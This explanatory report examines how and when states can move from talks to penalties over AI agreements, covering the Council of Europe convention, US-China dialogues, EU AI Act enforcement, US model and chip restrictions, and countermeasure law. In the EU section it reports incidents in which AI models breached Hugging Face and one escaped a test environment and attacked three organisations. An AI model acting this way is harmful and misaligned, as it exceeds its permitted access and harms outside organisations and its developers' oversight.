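# When to stop negotiating and start enforcing international AI agreements

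## What is a non-compliance case, and which AI commitments could give rise to one?

A state that signs an international agreement on artificial intelligence may break it, as with treaties on weapons, trade and pollution, and the other parties must then decide how to respond. Suppose several states have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Training, the computation that produces a model, usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. One member notices that a data centre in another member's territory is using far more electricity than its declared work would explain. The cause could be a forbidden training run or a cloud business that has just won a large customer. The suspicious state can ask for an explanation, press for an inspection, or start imposing penalties immediately. If there is a forbidden run, it continues while the parties decide what to do.

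A non-compliance case is the course of events from that first suspicion to the settlement or penalty that ends it. Treaties differ in their details, but a case that runs its full length has six steps:

1. A signal reaches one of the parties. It might be a satellite image, a shipment of chips that never arrived where its papers said it would, or an engineer who talks.
2. In consultation, the other parties ask the suspected state directly to explain itself. Nobody has formally decided anything yet.
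3. In an investigation, inspectors or analysts check the explanation against records, sensors and sites. This is verification (checking whether a party does what it promised) aimed at a single suspicion.
4. A finding is a formal decision by an authorised body that the state has broken its commitment. The body may also make a referral, which passes the case to an institution with stronger powers, such as the UN Security Council.
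5. A penalty is any cost that others impose because of the violation, from loss of benefits under the agreement to trade sanctions.
6. The state returns to compliance: it stops, undoes what it can, and the others lift the penalty.

Few real cases are this orderly. States skip steps, repeat them or take two at once, and they sometimes wait between steps because the rules require a delay or because nobody wants to act first. Talks rarely end when penalties begin, since the parties still have to negotiate the return to compliance. So deciding to "stop negotiating" usually means adding pressure while talks continue.

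AI looks least like older subjects of arms control at the sixth step. A state can shut down a data centre while inspectors watch, but a trained model is a file, so a state that has finished training one can hand over a copy and keep another. A return to compliance is therefore worth much more before the training run ends than after.

### Two ways to get it wrong

The other parties can err by penalising a state that was complying or by leaving a violator alone. Penalising a compliant state harms an innocent party, discredits whoever made the finding, and gives the accused a good reason to leave the agreement. If a violator is left alone, it can complete the violation, and the parties that kept their word will think they were foolish to do so.

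With a fixed body of evidence, the parties can miss fewer violations only by punishing more innocent states, and vice versa. More violators escape if the parties demand near-certainty before acting, but if they act on a single unusual electricity bill, they will eventually punish a state for an ordinary cloud business. Better evidence reduces both errors. Collecting it takes time, though, and delay is harmful if the suspected state is guilty, because a correct finding that arrives after the model exists has much the same effect as no finding.

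The parties have some reason to lean towards acting early, because they can lift a mistaken penalty and nobody can reliably undo a finished model. This reason is not sufficient, since a mistaken penalty against a major power could bring down the whole agreement, and there may be no second chance to negotiate one.

Both errors presuppose that everyone knows what counts as a violation. When a commitment is vague, the parties can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone broke it. This vagueness is the main difficulty with existing AI commitments.

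### What states have actually promised

Three kinds of text need keeping apart. A binding duty is a legal obligation, and breaking it entitles other states to a legal response. A political promise is a public undertaking by leaders or governments; breaking it costs trust and reputation. A proposal commits nobody. As of December 2026 there is no known binding global agreement that puts verified limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. (The EU AI Act and the White House accord with AI companies concern what firms do, so a breach of either is not a case between states.)

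The AI commitment closest to a binding duty is in the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the UK, the US and seven other states signed it on 5 September 2024, but signing alone does not bind them. According to a legal commentary on LexBlog, the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. States that ratify must adopt or keep measures to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

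The convention's compliance procedures matter more for a non-compliance case than the number of ratifications, and they are weak. Each party reports on its own conduct to a Conference of the Parties, a forum of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also name a domestic body to oversee compliance. The Conference can make recommendations and help the parties reach a "friendly settlement" of disputes. Lawyers writing on LexBlog thought enforcement against any party was very unlikely and expected the forum to work through public pressure. GPPi adds that the negotiators exempted national-security uses and softened the rules for private companies, and that China is absent. A secret training run with a military purpose would probably fall outside the convention, which sets no ceiling on training in any case.

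The US and China, whose compliance would matter most to any limit on frontier AI, have made only political promises to each other on AI. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

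The incident channel is the part that could conceivably give rise to a case, because a government could fail to send a warning it owed. Proving this would be very hard. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had left "incident" undefined. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. A government that did not report a model that had escaped its developers' control could say it had not thought the event serious enough to require a warning.

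At least some people on the Chinese side have seen the gap. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, suggested in October that the two governments agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when a side fails to report. Agreeing on the last item would make reporting closer to an obligation than a courtesy. That conflicts with Washington's stated position. In a post that Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

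### Did the dialogue meet on time?

The two governments did set themselves one checkable task, to hold the next exchange on schedule, but their texts differ on the date. The exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It was the "next" exchange because the two sides' negotiators had already discussed AI at trade consultations shortly before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

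On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service. A month later Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). As of 17 November neither government had announced a date. A week later, a photo caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for November.

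No public report of a formal session has appeared since, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met by November. Officials had been in contact, and the two presidents talked about superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November. Either government could argue that these contacts counted as an "exchange", and nobody is responsible for deciding whether they did. If it can be this unclear whether a meeting took place, a dispute between the two governments over a hidden training run would be far harder to settle.

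### From Shenzhen to Manchester

The Shenzhen summit produced an understanding about weapons, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described to CNBC the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent gave the understanding three different scopes: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target would breach the first wording but might well not breach the third. Bessent mentioned no method of checking compliance, and it is hard to see what an outsider could inspect, since the evidence would lie inside each side's command systems.

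Trump said that he and China's leader both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, neither country could be shown to have broken the commitment, so it could not give rise to a non-compliance case.

Other governments have been more specific about what they want. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it when the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared, and it remains open for signature. The signatories want companies to submit to mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.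 They also ask UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That last request comes closest to a procedure for handling non-compliance cases, with inspectors to investigate and an agreed trigger for consultation. But the appeal doesn't create the institution, and the signatories took on no duty that another state could enforce. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

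According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. This is a promise about conduct, so someone could break it. But because companies made the pledge alongside governments, it is not obvious whether to hold the developer or the state where it is based responsible for a skipped test. A treaty would have to settle that before anyone could open a case.

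Signatories to a declaration also cannot accuse a state outside it of breaking it, however alarming that state's conduct, because the state has promised them nothing. A week after Paris, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the US and nine other countries had reportedly signed. Mao answered that states should not form closed and exclusive circles, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面).

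Britain has the most ambitious plan, but it has not yet been agreed. In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) said that Andy Burnham intends to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks would be a real advance on the other texts, if they survive negotiation. The US has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported, and the G20 works by consensus.

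### What an inspector would count

None of these texts limits how large a model a state may train. Draft treaties by researchers outside government do, and most such proposals would monitor training compute and the chips that supply it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A common rule of thumb gives it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

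where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Only specialised chips can do that much arithmetic in a useful time. An Nvidia H100, the unit used in many proposals, performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in realistic use. The run above would take 10,000 H100s about three and a half months, or 100,000 of them about ten days. Because chips differ in speed, negotiators would convert them into H100-equivalents before setting a ceiling. These run times also give a rough idea of how long the other parties would have to respond, which gets shorter as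 a state gathers more chips in one place.

Commitments about chips are easier to verify than any other AI commitments. Software and ideas are easy to copy, but the most advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers, and large clusters need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Governments already use chips as a point of control. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The US imposed these limits unilaterally, not under an agreement with China.

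Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to get the same ability, so a fixed compute ceiling permits more capable models every year. The same chips also run finished models for customers, which is a legitimate business and looks much like training from outside the building. An inspector can work out how much training a site could have done by counting its chips, but needs logs, sensors or people willing to talk to learn what the site actually did.

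## How have governments moved from talks to penalties over AI so far?

No state has taken another through a non-compliance case over AI. The nearest evidence is how governments have dealt with companies, with the European Commission enforcing the EU AI Act and the United States restricting AI models and chips. These cases are easier than a dispute between states. A company has offices and bank accounts that a regulator can reach, it usually wants to keep its customers, and it can't withdraw from a law the way a state can from a treaty. If a regulator moves slowly against a company, a treaty body will probably not move faster against a government. Quick action by a regulator is weaker evidence of how fast a treaty body could act, because it may depend on powers that states would never give to such a body.

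### The EU's order of powers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, on the EU market. It covers companies wherever they are based, including the large American developers. All of them must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would be well over that threshold.

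The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The office can start by requesting information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. After an alert, the office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

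The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and allows evaluators all the access that the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights (its trained parameters). The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. Arms inspectors would be glad to have this much access, but it is hard to imagine a major power accepting it for a military data centre.

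The Commission's next power, under Article 93, is to ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The last step is a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act or for refusing information, access or a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

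The AI Office can hold talks with a company at most of these stages but is never required to. It "may initiate a structured dialogue" before it requests information, access or measures. If, during talks about measures, the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

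The Commission may also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests an infringement at first sight. The law sets out an order of steps but few deadlines. Articles 91 to 93 do not limit how long a dialogue may last, and the Commission decides when to end it.

### What the Commission has done with them

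For the first year the European Commission could do little except talk, because the companies' duties began a year before its enforcement powers. (Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.) The AI Office used the time for what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In an FAQ, the Commission describes these as "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls the supervision of that year as very cooperative.

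Two incidents followed that were hard to treat as matters for friendly dialogue. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). When OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Commission's powers were still days or weeks from taking effect.

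| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Companies' duties begin | – |
| 20 July 2026 | Commission adopts its procedure for evaluations and fines | 11½ months |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 13 days |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal information requests to model providers | 22 days |
| By 9 October 2026 | Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | up to 6½ weeks |
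| By 24 November 2026 | Commission sends both companies further questions | roughly 6 weeks |
| 4 December 2026 | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January | 10 days or more |

Before the October requests, the AI Office reviewed documents that the two companies had disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the later questions covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

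More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still gathering information. If it opens proceedings, it will still have to issue preliminary findings, hear the companies' answers and reach a decision before it can impose any fine.

A disagreement about the law may explain some of the delay. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies have admitted the central facts, but it is still unclear whether either broke a rule, which is a milder form of the problem of vague commitments.

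### Was Europe too slow?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that the Commission's working methods did not suit fast-changing developments. He added that enforcement of the EU AI Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The same newsletter summarises a New York Times investigation which found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

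The Commission has responded by pointing to its current work, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. In Dublin in October, she added that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. She did not say how long the questioning would last or what would end it. In November, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter to EU leaders calling for the Commission to follow its questions with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines.

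The criticism is fair about staff but less fair about the first weeks. Twenty-two days from gaining a power to using it is quick for a public authority, and asking questions before imposing a fine protects companies that have done nothing wrong. Most of the delay came from the Act's schedule. A year without enforcement may be reasonable when companies are learning new rules, but it could be too long for a treaty. A state with 10,000 H100s could complete three training runs of the size described earlier, one after another, before anyone had the power to demand its records.

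The European Commission has not yet fined any model provider, so Europe offers more evidence about the early steps than about penalties, and none about how a large developer responds when talks fail.

### The US acted first and wrote the rules later

The United States restricted two companies' models within one month. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. It could hardly have imposed one, since it invoked no existing statute for the purpose and Congress had not passed a new one, as Just Security pointed out.

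On 12 June, before the administration had put the order into effect, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. Export controls are legal limits on supplying technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure on Fable 5 a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models, and it restored them on 1 July.

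OpenAI had not planned to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model but paused the rollout at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that the model would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE (2026) reported that the company objected to this arrangement as a "long-term default" but described cooperation as the best way to wider access.

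The first measure may have made it unnecessary to impose the second. OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it probably took a request from the same government more seriously. The timing fits this explanation, but two events in one month cannot prove it. OpenAI may also have cooperated for other reasons, such as wanting good relations with a government that is also a customer.

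Neither measure was strictly a penalty, because the government acted over security concerns and there was no agreed testing rule for Anthropic to break. The withdrawal was closer to an interim measure, a temporary restriction while a government checks the facts, and it was fast for one. It also shows that a restriction can come before any agreement on what the restricted party must do to have it lifted.

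Critics concentrated on that last point. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval, PYMNTS reported. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects that a programme presented as voluntary had become involuntary preapproval. Publishing the rules might have answered some of this criticism. The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August, about two months after the order, but declined to make it public, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information (November 2026) reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework".

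The government could act quickly because it was using an existing legal power, on its own, against a company in its own territory. An international body enforcing a treaty would need votes, and the targeted state would ask which commitment it had broken. If nobody could answer, other parties might side with that state. The measure also restricted only the use of the models, so Anthropic still had them. That did not matter much when the worry was who could use them, but it would matter more with a state that had secretly trained a forbidden model and would still have it after a similar measure.

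### A pledge with no next step

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page AI safety accord at the White House. The signatories promise "robust internal controls" against hacking and partnerships with outside auditors, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequence for a company that ignores it.

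The accord contains the beginnings of verification, since an outside auditor might discover that a company's controls were poor, but it provides no procedure for what happens next. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the companies' own leaders. That small change would matter a great deal for timing, because an agency can start asking questions the day it receives a bad report, whereas a company's management can keep it to itself.

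David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing security laws would punish companies that neglected these problems. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Both can be right, but the advocates' point is stronger here because the purpose of acting early is to prevent irreversible harm. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The accord can't show how long governments negotiate before imposing penalties, but it does show how easily a government can obtain a promise when it doesn't address when penalties would begin.

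### Three months from a suspect chip to a blacklisting

Export controls on AI chips provide a more complete case, with a suspicion, an emergency restriction and a penalty. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip manufactured by TSMC of Taiwan. American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department, as Reuters reported on 22 October, and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

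The US government acted before that dispute was settled. According to Reuters, it ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI from 11 November, about three weeks after the first reports. This interim restriction also affected customers who had not been accused of wrongdoing. On 15 January 2025, twelve weeks after the suspicions became public, the Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, which bars listed companies from obtaining American technology without a licence.

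This was fast for a penalty that rested on technical evidence, largely because of the kind of evidence involved. A chip is a physical object that an independent laboratory can examine, and the manufacturer had its own records and a strong interest in cooperating. The United States also didn't need anyone's consent. An investigator looking for a forbidden training run would have no such object to examine, and the company or state holding the records might be the suspect.

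Even so, the action came late. Citing government officials, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the chips and that Huawei had all of them. Blacklisting Sophgo could block further orders but not recover those chips. The case against TSMC took even longer. In April 2025, six months after the discovery, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more and that the investigation was still under way.

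## What does international law require before a state may penalise another?

The legal analysis starts with the penalty and only then turns to the violation that provoked it. A state needs no justification for a penalty that breaks none of its international obligations. Stopping chip sales to a foreign company usually breaks none, which helps explain how the US could blacklist Sophgo so quickly. Freezing another government's bank deposits, or barring its airline from an agreed route, may violate a treaty that binds the state imposing the penalty. If it does, that state must either show that the penalty is a lawful countermeasure or first suspend the treaty.

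These are default rules, for agreements that have no enforcement procedure of their own.

### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation towards its target, such as cutting back diplomatic contacts, imposing an embargo or ending voluntary aid. A state may do these things as soon as it becomes suspicious, without talks, notice or proof, and they remain lawful even if the suspicion is wrong. In an AI case, it could stop voluntarily sharing safety research, refuse new export licences for chips, or walk out of a dialogue.

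It is not always clear whether an obligation exists. When Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, European Community members and three other countries temporarily banned Argentine imports at Britain's request. The ban conflicted with the world trade agreement of the time, and governments disputed whether the agreement's national-security exception excused it. Governments could have the same dispute over an embargo on AI chips.

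### When a state may break its own promise

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a wronged state may use to make the wrongdoer comply. Chatham House (2024), a London policy institute, calls countermeasures a well-established response to violations of international law, although governments still debate how and when to use them in cyberspace. The usual statement of the rules is the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 experts (Chatham House, 2024). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals often treat them as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

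Article 49 permits countermeasures only against a state that has committed a violation. No court has to confirm the violation first, but a state that relies on its own judgement "acts at its peril", according to the commission's commentary, as reproduced by ILSA, a law students' association. If the accused state is innocent, the state that took countermeasures has broken the law, even if its mistake was sincere. A party to an AI agreement that wrongly freezes another's assets may therefore owe compensation, but the law on countermeasures does not make it liable for waiting too long to act.

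The violation must also be the state's own, which could be hard to show if a private company did the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among its open problems how to tell whether a company's violation has government backing. Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by obliging each state to prevent forbidden training runs on its territory. A government that failed to take the required steps would then have broken its own obligation, no matter who owned the chips.

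Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Parties to a limit on AI training would have a good claim to be injured by a secret run, because each holds back on the understanding that the others will too. For states outside the agreement, the law is unsettled. The International Law Commission found few examples of such states taking countermeasures and left the matter open in Article 54 of its articles on state responsibility. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain planned to give Yugoslavia the one year's notice that their aviation agreement required, but then stopped the flights immediately on moral and political grounds. Yugoslavia called this unlawful. The journal article *Countermeasures of Others* examines whether one state may act at another's request.

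Under Article 52, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply. It must then give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The commission set no waiting period, and a state can send the demand and the notice at almost the same time. If a state needs to take "urgent countermeasures" to preserve its rights, it can skip the notice and the offer, but not the demand.

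Other rules limit what the state may then do:

- **Proportionality (Article 51).** The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the violation is and which rights are at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, but that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting the Danube in response.
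- **No force (Article 50).** A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, which leaves bombing a data centre to the separate law of self-defence. It may not violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats either.
- **Reversibility (Article 49).** As far as possible, the state must choose measures that it can undo. It can freeze assets, for example, but destroying them would look like punishment, which is not a lawful purpose.
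- **Third parties (Article 49).** A countermeasure does not excuse breaking a promise to some other state. Companies that merely lose business cannot complain, but in 2008 a tribunal held that foreign investors had rights of their own under the North American trade agreement, which a countermeasure against their government could not remove. Seizing a foreign cloud company's chips might raise the same problem.

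A state must end its countermeasures as soon as the other state has complied (Article 53). It must also suspend them if the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the accused state is obstructing the court.

Compliance includes repairing the injury, which in an AI case might mean deleting the model. The accused state could keep a hidden copy, so the two sides could disagree for years about whether the countermeasures must end.

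### Pan Am's flight to Paris

The leading decision on countermeasures during talks, *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (United Nations, 1978), arose from a dispute over a Pan Am flight. In 1978 the American airline planned to fly from the US West Coast to Paris, moving its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. France refused permission, arguing that its 1946 aviation agreement with the US did not allow the change of aircraft. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded the plane at Orly Airport and told the captain to return to London with everyone still on board.

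The US proposed binding arbitration the next day. Five days later, it ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules, the first step towards restricting their flights. France accepted arbitration in principle but objected to the order. On 31 May, the US issued a second order, which would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July. The governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, and the US never carried out the second order.

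The tribunal decided in December that the US had been entitled to act as it did. It found no rule against countermeasures during negotiations, even though the aviation agreement required the parties to consult each other. It also found that Article 33 of the UN Charter did not rule them out, since the article sets only a general duty to seek to settle serious disputes by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. But the tribunal called countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party", and said a state using them must make a genuine effort to resolve the dispute and do everything in its power to speed up arbitration.

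Once a tribunal can act and has the power to order interim measures that would protect the injured state, that state loses the right to start countermeasures, at least to the extent that the tribunal can protect it instead. Until then, a promise to arbitrate in the future does not stop the state from taking countermeasures.

The threat may have helped, since the governments signed one day before the flights were due to stop. However, France had accepted arbitration in principle before the US made it, so the timing proves little. The facts were also undisputed, since everybody knew which aeroplane had landed at Orly, and the governments disagreed only about what their agreement meant. In a dispute over a hidden training run, the accused state might deny that the run happened, and the accuser would take a much larger legal risk by acting before an inspection.

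### Suspending the agreement itself

The injured parties might prefer to stop observing the AI agreement. The default rules for this are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the UK's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), has published in its treaty series. (The US has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.)

Article 60 allows parties to suspend or end a treaty in response to a material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other party to a two-state treaty may do either, as may all the other parties to a larger treaty if they agree unanimously. A single party may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator if the breach specially affects it. A party may also suspend its own obligations more broadly if the breach "radically changes the position of every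 party". A large secret training run might meet that test, but a declaration filed a week late surely would not.

The procedure in Article 65 is slow. A party must tell the others in writing what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If anyone objects, the parties must look for a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter. After 12 months without a solution, any party may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Three months is therefore the shortest normal wait, and the typical wait is probably longer because an accused state has good reason to object.

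As a penalty, suspension also has the drawback of releasing the injured state from its own promises, so a party that suspends a ceiling on training may start training larger models itself. That may be fair, but it adds to the activity the agreement was meant to prevent. A countermeasure leaves the ceiling in force for everyone, so it is the better tool if the aim is to bring the accused state back into compliance.

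### An undeclared training run, step by step

Suppose 20 states have agreed to cap training compute and declare large runs, but their treaty has no enforcement procedure. One party has good evidence that another is training a model above the cap without declaring it. The run is the one described earlier, which takes 10,000 H100s about three and a half months.

| Time | What the injured state may do | Main conditions |
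|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | End voluntary research exchanges, refuse new chip licences, recall its ambassador | These steps break no promise to the accused state |
| Day 1, after a demand to comply | Temporarily freeze assets or hold back a chip delivery that it had promised by treaty | A real violation, and a need too urgent for notice |
| After notice and an offer to talk | Suspend benefits under trade, aviation or technology agreements | A real violation; a proportionate measure without force |
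| After three months | Suspend the AI treaty | A material breach, and no objection |
| 12 months after an objection | Request conciliation | No solution by other means |

The injured state could lawfully complete the first three rows within a few days. It can also send the Article 65 notice on day 1, so that the three-month period begins while it tries other steps. Even so, the forbidden run will be nearly finished before the injured state can suspend the treaty. If the accused state had 100,000 H100s, the run would take about ten days.

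The evidence affects how severe the response may be. If the injured state can prove only that the other failed to declare a training run, it should choose a mild countermeasure, perhaps withholding its own declarations for a while. It could not safely respond by training a forbidden model, because it cannot reliably reverse that step.

Hacking into the data centre to slow the run would be legally risky even on day 1. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access to another state's computer infrastructure is unlawful, regardless of its effects. On that view, hacking is never retorsion, so it would have to meet all the conditions for a countermeasure.

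### Does the speed of AI count as urgency?

The commission allows urgent countermeasures without advance notice because a state that expects its assets to be frozen can quickly withdraw them from foreign banks. This reasoning fits some AI cases well. A state that is training a model on rented chips abroad could copy the unfinished model and move it elsewhere as soon as it received notice. The country hosting the chips would therefore have a good argument for cutting off access first and offering talks immediately afterwards.

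The argument that every AI case is urgent because the technology moves fast is less convincing. Article 52 concerns what is necessary to preserve the injured state's rights in a particular dispute. A notice can take an hour to send, so skipping it helps only when that hour matters. A general exception for AI would also encourage states to act when their evidence is weakest. The International Law Commission's examples of urgent measures are modest, such as temporary freezes and stay orders. An earlier version of the rule, discussed in the commission's *Summary record of the 2646th meeting* (2000), would have let a state immediately stop assets from leaving its territory but take full-scale countermeasures only if talks failed within a reasonable time. The final text doesn't require talks to fail first.

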